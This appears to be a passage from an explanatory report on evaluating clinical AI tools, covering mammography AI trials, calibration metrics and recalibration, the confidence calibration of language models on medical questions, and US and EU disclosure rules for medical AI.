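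PRAIM wasn't randomised. Each radiologist chose whether to use the AI, and if they tended to use it for certain kinds of scan, the two groups of women would have differed from the start. The study is still useful because it took place in ordinary practice with 119 radiologists. But an average over 12 sites can hide a site where the tool did badly, as it did on one machine in Switzerland.

Smaller prospective studies point the same way. Schurz and colleagues summarise ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, in which one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with half the work. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes using AI as an extra reader that sent scans back for review after two people had read them. Schurz and colleagues report that this raised cancer detection by 5% to 13% with hardly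 any more unnecessary recalls. Some of the researchers on the 2023 study worked for Kheiron, whose preset threshold had done badly in Aberdeen.

These results don't contradict the failures. In MASAI and PRAIM, a radiologist still read every scan, so a score that was too high usually added reading time instead of sending a healthy woman for tests. The 48% recall rate in Aberdeen came from simulating recall decisions based on Mia alone. A threshold set too high could still do harm in a MASAI-style programme, because a woman with cancer and a low score would not get the second reader who might have spotted it.

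A programme that screens similar women on similar machines can therefore reasonably adopt the AI that a trial tested, in the same role, after checking the threshold on its own scans. The trials give much weaker support for using a different AI, or for letting any AI decide without a radiologist. Schurz and colleagues point out that nobody can afford a trial of every AI with every machine, and propose testing tools on each region's stored scans instead. Such tests wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the AI's scores, which can make the results better or worse.

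Aberdeen has since tried AI again, in a prospective study called GEMINI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that routine screening found 106 cancers among 10,889 women in 2023, and AI support led to the diagnosis of 11 more. The AI couldn't read 10.4% of the scans sent to it because they fell outside its permitted uses, and a computer fault prevented scans from another 4,992 women from reaching it. The researchers compared 17 ways of using AI. According to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, the best was to replace one of the two human readers with AI and also use it as a final check, which saved work without recalling more women. Because this method was picked as the best of 17, its measured performance is probably slightly better than it would be in practice.

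The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the NHS, did not recommend AI for breast screening when those results came out. The next large UK test is the EDITH trial. It will compare several AI tools at 30 sites, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*.

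## Calibration, or whether a stated risk matches what happens

Raising a threshold, as researchers did with the mammography tools in Aberdeen and London, changes which patients a tool flags but not its scores. That is enough when staff see only a flag. But many tools also show a number, such as a 20% risk of sepsis, and people may act on the number itself. The article *Calibration* gives the example of a model that predicts whether IVF will lead to a live birth. If the model's predicted chances are far too high, couples get false hope, even if it ranks them perfectly from least to most likely to succeed.

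Calibration is the agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies, so for every risk x that a calibrated model states:

P(condition | stated risk = x) = x

This is a claim about groups. Nobody can check it on one patient, who either has the condition or doesn't.

Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUC measures. Halving every probability from ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, would leave its AUC at 0.91, but a woman's estimated risk of 16% would become 8%, below the usual 10% threshold for the advanced operation.

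A model can also be calibrated but useless. Humpherys and Jones (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it assigns every patient a risk equal to the prevalence. At Tufts, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, a program that displayed "3.3%" on every chart would be calibrated but would have an AUC of 0.5.

### The measures and what they miss

The simplest check, called calibration in the large, compares the observed number of cases with the expected number, which is the sum of all the stated risks. For ADNEX, the expected number was about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer, so the ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.23 (range 1.17 to 1.29).

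Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. Suppose a tool gives 500 patients a risk of 10% and another 500 a risk of 30%, but the condition occurs in 20% of each group. The stated risks add up to 200 expected cases and 200 occur, so the ratio of expected to observed cases is 1, even though the risk was too low for every patient in the first group and too high for every patient in the second.

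The calibration intercept makes the same comparison using odds. The odds of a risk are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The intercept is the amount researchers must add to the logarithm of every patient's odds to make the totals agree, and 0 is ideal. Van Calster and colleagues found an intercept of 0.81 for ADNEX, which means multiplying everyone's odds by about 2.25. A stated risk of 10% then becomes about 20%. Surgeons who applied the 10% threshold to those women were therefore in effect using a threshold of about 20%, and accepting four unnecessary advanced operations per cancer rather than the nine they intended.

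The calibration slope shows whether the risks are too spread out. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks too low. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, 75% of patients with a stated risk of 90% would have the condition, as would 25% of those with a stated risk of 10%. Overfitting typically produces this pattern, because it makes a model's risks too extreme for new patients. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (range 0.83 to 1.05), so its spread was about right and its main fault was that the risks were too low. A model could have an ideal intercept and slope and still be wrong for patients in the middle of the range, because the two values describe only one smooth adjustment.

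A calibration curve can show that kind of error. Researchers usually sort patients into ten groups by stated risk and plot each group's average stated risk against the share who had the condition. A perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line. The ADNEX curve lay almost entirely above it, so the stated risks were too low across almost the whole range. A group can include patients with very different risks, and the shape of the plot depends on where the groups begin and end, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve with its margin of error, which they consider the key tool for judging calibration. But a good curve for all patients can hide risks that are too high for men and too low for women, unless researchers also draw one for each sex. Checking every combination of patient characteristics is practically impossible.

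Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It is the average gap between stated risk and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |observed share − average stated risk|

The 1,000 imaginary patients above have an ECE of 0.10 if the researcher keeps the two groups apart and 0 if the researcher merges them. ECE also doesn't show whether the stated risks are too high or too low. It is misleadingly small for rare conditions, since a tool that gave every Tufts patient a 0% risk of sepsis would have an ECE of only 0.033.

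The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a patient with the condition and 0 for one without. A 20% risk scores 0.64 if the patient turns out to be ill and 0.04 if not. The true risks have the best possible expected score, so the Brier score is useful for comparing two models on the same patients. It combines calibration with ranking, though, so a poor score could come from a problem with either. It also depends on prevalence. A tool that gives every patient the prevalence as their risk scores 0.25 when half the patients are ill, but 0.03 at Tufts, which looks close to a perfect 0.

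Older papers often give a p-value from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated. A badly calibrated model can pass it in a small study, and a model with only a trivial error can fail it in a very large one.

### Why prevalence changes every stated risk

A model's risks combine two things: how common the condition was in the data the developers used, and how strongly a patient's findings point to it. Bayes' rule, written in odds, separates them:

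odds that this patient has the condition = odds before any findings × likelihood ratio

The odds before any findings come from the prevalence. The likelihood ratio is how much more common these findings are in people with the condition than in people without it. If the likelihood ratio is the same in a new place, only the first term changes, and dividing one equation by the other gives the correction:

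new odds = stated odds × (prior odds in the new place ÷ prior odds in the development data)

Many developers build their models on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, so the prior odds in the development data are 1. If such a model gives a patient a 70% risk, the patient's odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. In a population where 5% have the condition, the prior odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. The patient's new odds are 2.33 × 0.053, or 0.123, which is a risk of about 11%.

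| Risk stated by a model built at 50% prevalence | True risk at 20% prevalence | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 37% | 11% | 2% |
| 95% | 83% | 50% | 16% |

The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it shifts the intercept but leaves the slope at 1 and the AUC unchanged. A developer who reports only the AUC at the new site will therefore not detect the miscalibration.

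Humpherys and Jones work through a hypothetical case from breast imaging. Radiologists use a scale on which category 3 means "probably benign", with at most a 2% chance of cancer, and category 4A means a low suspicion of cancer. An AI gives a lesion a 70% chance of being category 3 and a 30% chance of being 4A. The ratio of category 3 to 4A was 90 to 10 in its training data, but is 60 to 40 in the clinic using it. Correcting for this difference changes the chances to 28% for category 3 and 72% for 4A. The risk of cancer rises from 2.5% to 4.6%, and the most likely category changes from 3 to 4A.

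### When the correction fails

The derivation assumes that the measurements of people with the condition follow the same pattern in both places, and that the measurements of people without it do too.

The sepsis alerts at Tufts show how badly this can fail. Tuttle and colleagues split their results by age. Among patients under 34, 0.7% of stays involved sepsis, and 22.9% of the stays with an alert were true cases. Among those over 69, 7.0% of stays involved sepsis. If prevalence were the only difference, the correction would put the positive predictive value (PPV) for the older group at about 76%, but it was 13.7%. The PPV was lower because the model flagged 32% of the older patients who never developed sepsis, compared with 0.8% of the younger ones, probably because older people in hospital often have abnormal measurements for other reasons. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its PPV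 is rough, but no plausible error would close the gap.

A second kind of failure can occur if, for example, a model uses age and a hospital has more disease than the development sites only because its patients are older. The model already gives those patients higher risks, so correcting for prevalence would count their age twice.

Changes in equipment also break the assumption. When a new mammography machine raises the AI's score for every woman, whether or not she has cancer, the likelihood ratios are wrong, and knowing the prevalence doesn't correct them. Prevalence alone doesn't show which of these situations applies, so a hospital needs to compare stated risks with outcomes in its own patients.

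### Recalibration and the data it needs

Recalibration means adjusting a finished model's risks to fit local outcomes, without retraining it. The simplest version changes only the intercept, so that the total number of expected cases matches the number observed. Logistic recalibration also changes the slope. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, list the methods that machine-learning developers use. Platt scaling is close to logistic recalibration. Temperature scaling adjusts only the spread of the risks, by dividing every log odds by the same number. Isotonic regression replaces the straight-line adjustment with steps that never go down, so it can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data.

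All of them need patients whose outcomes the hospital knows and whose data the developers did not use to build the model. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice that measuring calibration requires at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. The time needed to collect that many depends on the condition. Tufts recorded 1,049 sepsis cases in 11 weeks, so it would have 100 in about a week. A breast screening programme that finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women would have to screen about 15,000 women to find 100, and would then wait years to learn which cancers it had missed.

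Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on its 894 test patients. The calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal and the Brier score improved, but the AUC didn't change and accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. The corrected risks were higher, so more women crossed the threshold, which caught more cancers and raised more false alarms. That result is better if missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, so using it to choose between the two versions would have favored the worse-calibrated one.

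Recalibration also worked in very different populations. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* tested four models for predicting raised blood sugar in African migrants, in middle-aged people in Soweto and in a Swedish prevention programme. After the researchers adjusted the intercept and slope, the ratios of expected to observed cases came close to 1 in every group, but adjusting a model and checking it on the same people brings the ratio to 1 automatically. The average remaining gap between stated and observed risk is more informative. It was 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points among the migrants and 0.5 to 2.3 in Sweden. Even after recalibration, the FINDRISK model had the smallest gap in both of those groups but the largest in Soweto.

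The adjustment goes out of date as patients, treatments and machines change. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, attributes part of the established scores' reputation to maintenance. The owners of one widely used American family of models re-estimate them periodically.

### What miscalibration does to decisions

Whether a wrong risk matters depends on whether it changes what somebody does. Net benefit, a measure from decision theory, puts a number on this. It starts from t, the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. At exactly that risk, the expected good and harm of acting are equal, so t × benefit = (1 − t) × harm, and the harm of one false positive is worth t ÷ (1 − t) of the benefit of one true positive. Net benefit is the true positives minus the false positives at that exchange rate, per patient:

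net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest relabelling the scale for the threshold probability t as "preference", since t reflects how a clinician or patient weighs missed disease against unnecessary treatment and isn't a property of the model.

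In the Tufts results, for example, the sepsis model flagged 650 true cases among 31,951 stays at a score of 25 or more, and its specificity implies about 3,830 false flags. The table compares using the model with responding to every patient as if an alert had fired.

| Risk at which acting becomes worthwhile (t) | False alerts accepted per true one | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone as flagged |
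|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | +0.018 | +0.013 |
| 5% | 19 | +0.014 | −0.018 |
| 10% | 9 | +0.007 | −0.075 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.010 | −0.209 |

At t = 10%, the model has the same net benefit as finding 7 sepsis patients per 1,000 stays with no false alerts. At t = 20%, the harm from false alerts outweighs the benefit of true ones, so the hospital would do better without the tool. The break-even point is 14.5%, the model's PPV, because net benefit is always zero when t equals the share of flagged patients who are ill.

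The right threshold t depends on the response to an alert, and is lower for a two-minute check by a nurse than for starting strong antibiotics. The figures also count each stay once. If each prediction were counted separately, the PPV would be 4% and the break-even t about 4%, which may be too low for staff who have to respond to every alert.

A calibrated model can't have a negative net benefit, apart from chance. If it flags only patients whose stated risk is at least 20%, and the risks are right, then at least 20% of the flagged patients are ill. The negative figure at Tufts arises because the cut-off stayed at a score of 25, and Epic's scores aren't percentage risks. A hospital that wanted to act only at a risk of 20% or more would have to find the score that corresponds to a 20% risk in its own patients and use that higher cut-off.

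*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes how miscalibration in either direction causes harm. When the stated risks are too high, the model flags patients it shouldn't and can do worse than treating no one, mainly when the threshold t is above the prevalence. When they are too low, it misses patients it should flag and can do worse than treating everyone, mainly when t is below the prevalence.

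The model built at 50% prevalence can cause the first kind of harm when a doctor uses it in the population with 5% prevalence. The doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%, and the model gives 1,000 people a risk of 70%. Only about 109 of them are ill, so the net benefit of treating all 1,000 is 109 − 891 × 0.25, or about −114 true positives. If their risks had been corrected to 11%, the doctor would have treated none of them, for a net benefit of zero.

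Some miscalibrated models are still worth using. ADNEX's risk estimates were too low, but at a threshold of t = 10% its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman the advanced operation. It also did better than both simple policies across the range of thresholds clinicians had proposed, from 5% to 40%.

Calibration can also matter more than a difference in AUC. *Calibration* cites a test of two models on 2 million UK patients. Both models predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.771. A version of the older Framingham model had a higher AUC but was poorly calibrated, so the article treats it as less useful.

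### How rarely developers report it

A review by Rezaeianzadeh, Leung and colleagues covered 91 new models for lung cancer screening, published between January 2020 and January 2026. According to AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026), 56 are for selecting people to scan and 35 are for assessing whether a nodule on a scan is malignant. The reviewers found AUCs from about 0.70 to above 0.90, but calibration results were much harder to find.

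| Type of model | Number | Studies reporting calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to scan, without a biomarker | 26 | 7 on the developers' own data, 3 on outside data |
| Choosing whom to scan, with a biomarker | 30 | 11, mostly as a graph without figures |
| Judging a nodule | 35 | 14 on the developers' own data, 5 on outside data |

Calibration matters most on outside data, because a model nearly always fits the population used to develop it. Only 8 of the 61 models without a biomarker or for nodules had their calibration checked on outside data. The reviewers worried most about the nodule models, because those models' results directly inform decisions about biopsies and repeat scans. Underestimating risk can delay a diagnosis, and overestimating it can lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure. The reviewers judged none of the 91 models ready for clinical use and thought validating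 and updating the established ones was more urgent than building more.

The established models need that work too. *Improving Lung Cancer Screening Selection* applied five of them to a large sample of the general population in the northern Netherlands, and all five overestimated the risk to some degree. A screening programme that invites everyone above a fixed risk would then scan more people than planned, and the extra people would be those with the least to gain. One of the five, from Liverpool, has a newer version that overestimates less.

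*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine, not only in lung cancer, have repeatedly found that calibration is the measure researchers most often omit, frequently even in studies that claim external validation.

### Language models that state their own confidence

Clinicians also ask medical questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text rather than a risk score. Calibration still applies if the event being predicted is "this answer is correct". A language model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

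There are three common ways to get a confidence figure. The most direct is to ask the model for a number, and researchers call that number stated or verbalised confidence. Anyone can do this with any chatbot and understand the result.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, studied this as a remedy for overconfidence. The method requires access to the probabilities, which a chatbot doesn't show its users. The probabilities also become less reliable after developers train a model on human feedback, according to earlier work that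 Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) cite in *Just how sure are you?*.

The last method measures agreement. The researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and counts how often it gives the same answer. This takes ten times as much computing, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) measured the stated confidence of six models on 2,000 exam-style questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After answering a question, each model rated its answer from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain).

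| Model | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The more accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but was overconfident and ranked fifth on calibration. Calibration differed more between specialties than between most models. The expected calibration error, averaged over the six models, was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

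The smallest of these errors are hard to interpret. Boie and colleagues calculated each ECE on 100 questions and averaged the results over the specialties. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that got 90% right would show an ECE of very roughly 0.02 to 0.05 by chance, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is therefore not meaningful, and the true error of both is probably below 0.06. The instructions also asked models to rate their certainty, not to give a probability, so a reply of "80" did not strictly mean an 80% chance of being right. Boie and colleagues accept that models may use the scale differently. All six models also have successors.

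Senoglu and colleagues found far larger errors when they tested small open models on questions about medical images. The table shows results for Google's MedGemma-4B on three sets of questions, from easy to hard. In the last three columns, the AUC is the chance that a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Questions | Correct answers | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, after training | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, SteerConf | AUC, after training |
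|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 0.146 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.445 | 0.302 | 0.097 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.656 | 0.487 | 0.184 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

If the untrained model was overconfident on all three sets of questions, its average confidence was about 85% on the easy set and about 90% on the other two. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 24%, but its confidence did not fall.

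SteerConf asks each question several times, with instructions that call for more or less caution, and combines the replies. It lowered the ECE on all three sets. Another method, which collects several answers and averages their stated confidence, had a worse average ECE than asking once (0.553 compared with 0.416). Both methods combine repetition with stated confidence, so neither isolates the effect of agreement between answers.

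Senoglu and colleagues used repetition to train the model instead. They had it answer each training question ten times, counted how many answers were right, and trained it to move its stated confidence towards that share. They did the same with the image replaced by a black rectangle, to teach the model to be less confident when it had no picture to rely on. The training cut the average ECE from 0.416 to 0.155.

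On the easy questions, SteerConf had a much lower ECE than the trained model but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence figures clustered around its average accuracy, much like the program that shows "3.3%" on every chart. The trained model would be more useful to a doctor deciding which answers to check, despite its higher ECE. Its advantage was largest on OmniMedVQA, the source of its training questions. On the hardest set, no method did better than guessing.

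An AI's confidence in its answer, even when perfectly calibrated, is different from the patient's risk. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort for whom an AI gives acid reflux as the most likely cause, with a probability of 52%. Three dangerous causes, including a heart attack and a tear in the main artery, have a combined probability of 30%. People with reflux have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. Weighting the risk of each possible cause by its probability puts this patient's risk at 5.6%, more than fifty times as high. An AI that replied "reflux, 52% confident" would be properly calibrated if such answers were right 52% of the time, but a doctor who read only that reply could send home a patient who needed urgent tests.

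## What developers disclose and what regulators require

A hospital that buys an AI tool rarely sees data on the patients used to measure its accuracy. The developer chooses those patients and runs the test. How much the hospital learns about the test depends largely on which documents regulators require from the developer.

An accuracy figure first appears in the developer's own test report. If the tool counts as a medical device in the United States, the developer submits the results to the FDA, which usually publishes a short summary once it authorizes the tool for sale. The instructions for use repeat part of that summary. Marketing material tends to give the best figure and omit the details. A performance figure binds the developer only if the hospital insists on including it in the contract.

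FDA summaries of tools that flag urgent scans typically report sensitivity and specificity on a few hundred stored scans, about half of which show the condition. That prevalence tends to be left out of what buyers are told. A buyer who sees only the two percentages in a brochure may not realise that a far larger share of the flags will be false among the hospital's own patients, where the condition is rarer.

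### Two routes through the FDA

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The developer must show that its tool is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The new tool must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Developers of AI tools usually show equivalence by running the tool on stored patient data and comparing the results with the predicate's published figures or a fixed target. The route doesn't require them to test the tool on new patients as they arrive.

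A low- or moderate-risk tool with no predicate can take the De Novo route, in which the developer must show that the tool is safe and effective in its own right. If the FDA agrees, it writes "special controls", including tests that later tools of the same kind must pass, and the new tool can serve as their predicate. Kintsugi's founder described the company's De Novo submission as still "upcoming" in November 2025, according to the FDA's summary of a public meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which normally involves clinical trials.

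The weakness of the 510(k) route is that a predicate may have little evidence behind it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. Each tool could also be slightly worse than its predecessor and still be cleared. Special controls limit this decline by holding every generation to the same tests, but those tests mostly measure accuracy on stored data.

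Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered trial, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or readmission. Another 28 trials measured accuracy or a similar stand-in for such outcomes. Nine of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 100 people.

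The count of three is probably too low. It relies mainly on trial registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, and a summary written at clearance can't cite a trial that starts later. For example, the AI in MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, got its first US clearance in 2018, and the trial began in 2021. A screening tool also doesn't always need a trial of patient outcomes. If doctors already know that early treatment helps, good evidence that the tool finds treatable cases earlier may be enough. Even so, the true number would have to be many times higher for most cleared tools to have been through such a trial.

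### Missing studies and recalls

Two research teams have asked whether devices with less evidence have more problems after clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall, adjusted for company type, year and specialty, were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (range 1.6 to 4.7).

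Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. The last column below gives the one-year recall risk, estimated by their statistical model, for a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no safety reports against it.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Share recalled | Modelled risk of recall within a year |
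|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

The raw recall rate is about three times as high when no study is reported, but most of that gap disappears in the model. The hazard ratio for missing information was 1.39, with a range from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still describe it as one of the most significant factors. They counted a factor as raising the risk if its estimated probability of doing so was at least 80%, a looser standard than most medical research uses.

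Hardware may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices combining software with equipment had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this, and their 182 recalls include 27 for physical or biochemical hazards, which have little to do with an algorithm's accuracy. They also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Large public companies make many of the scanners, and a scanner with an AI feature may reach the market without a clinical study of that feature. In that case, a lack of clinical studies would be correlated with recalls even if neither caused the other.

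Ren and colleagues may have adjusted too much, though. Their model also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported. If a poorly tested tool causes problems that lead to a recall, adjusting for those problems hides part of the harm done by poor testing. The true association probably lies between the two estimates.

Neither study can show that requiring a trial would have prevented a recall. "No reported validation" means only that the public documents mention none, so a developer may have run a test without describing it. A recall also depends on somebody noticing a fault. The mammography AI that missed nearly a quarter of cancers on one machine in Switzerland showed no sign of trouble until researchers checked it against outcomes. A tool with few users, or one whose mistakes look like ordinary missed diagnoses, could be inaccurate for years without being recalled.

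In *PROACTIVE-AI*, Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) trained a model to predict which devices would be recalled. It had an AUC of 0.96 on 261 test devices and caught 10 of the 12 recalled ones. But the recalled and non-recalled devices came from different datasets, and a language model filled in missing details mainly for the recalled ones. The predictor may have learned to recognise the filled-in details, which would be the same kind of data leakage that inflates the reported accuracy of depression detectors.

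### Tools outside device review

Congress removed some software from the FDA's remit in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the act, decision-support software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so mammography AI doesn't qualify. It must work with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its advice independently, rather than rely mainly on the software.

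Sepsis scores are harder to classify. They use information from the record, but a nurse can't easily review how a long series of decision trees produced a score of 37, especially in an emergency. The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, so sepsis alerts generally count as devices. In April 2024 the agency authorised one such tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. Yet hospitals have relied for years on sepsis alerts that no device regulator had reviewed, including Epic's model, which spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation.

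The FDA also chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk products that meet the definition of a device, a policy called enforcement discretion. In January 2026 it reissued its decision-support guidance and extended this policy to some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation. The FDA's treatment of consumer products depends heavily on what a company says its product is for. Apple sought clearance for its high blood pressure alert. Whoop sold a blood pressure feature for its wristband as a wellness product, and the FDA sent it a warning letter in July 2025. In January 2026 the agency also relaxed its policy on such wellness features.

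### The label on record systems, and its removal

For tools built into hospital records, the main US disclosure rule came from a different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Its rule HTI-1 took effect for predictive tools in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that developers had to show users 31 "source attributes", including who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks and training data, how the developer had validated it, and how well it performed. Such a label is called a model card. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), disclose publicly how they did so.

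HTI-1 never required tools to perform well, or even to be tested on outside data. A developer with no external results could state on the label that the information wasn't available, which would still have helped buyers see which tools nobody had tested elsewhere.

ONC proposed dropping the label in December 2025 and finalized the change in October 2026, in a rule called HTI-5. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes both the label and the risk-management duties. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duties still apply in early December.

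ONC's main argument was that nobody used the label. According to a comment letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), ONC wrote that most clinical users lack the time or training for source attributes, and that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also argued that the expected savings hadn't appeared, that other healthcare technology companies didn't face the same requirement, and that removing it would encourage innovation. The full rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), adds that lighter requirements will bring in more competitors and leave developers more time for their customers' needs. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record developers, welcomed several of the changes. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, which drops 14 of 60 certification criteria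 and revises seven others.

ONC is probably right that few clinicians read model cards at the bedside, but that is weak evidence against requiring them. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed removing it. Healthcare Dive also reported, when ONC finalised HTI-1, that the rule aimed the information at a limited set of users. Nonalgorithmic notes that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the real readers of model cards are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor tools.

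California had evidence on that point from its own inquiry into hospitals' use of algorithms, which began in 2022. Many hospitals told the state that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that "proprietary walls" hid important information about the model. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 members rated transparency as important. The survey is less persuasive, because people who join such a group are likely to value transparency, and rating it as important doesn't show that they would read a label.

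Once HTI-5 takes effect, the remaining federal rule for many of these tools will be the one against discrimination in healthcare. It requires hospitals to look for tools that could disadvantage patients by race, sex, age or disability, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a tool is accurate.

### Labels on medical devices

For tools that count as devices, the FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on what developers should submit and put on the label. It recommends stating that the device uses AI, what data it takes in, how it performed overall and in different patient groups, and where it is known to perform poorly. It also includes a sample model card. Such guidance is not binding, and a draft carries even less weight. The FDA also lets developers agree on some future updates in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". A hospital may therefore be using a newer version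 of the model than the one that produced the published accuracy figure.

The EU's AI Act goes further, at least as written. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. This covers most diagnostic software. Developers of such tools must test them on suitable data, state in the instructions how accurate they are and by which measures, describe circumstances that could make them less accurate, and design them so that a person can oversee them. The act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the act's direct requirements, arguing that they duplicate existing device law. The stated accuracy still wouldn't be the PPV at a particular hospital,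 but the buyer could test the tool against it.

### A claimed error rate in Texas

Consumer law applies whether or not a tool is a medical device. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product for summarising patients' records, not for screening. At least four large Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which would mean that its summaries almost never contained serious invented statements. The Texas attorney general investigated, concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024.

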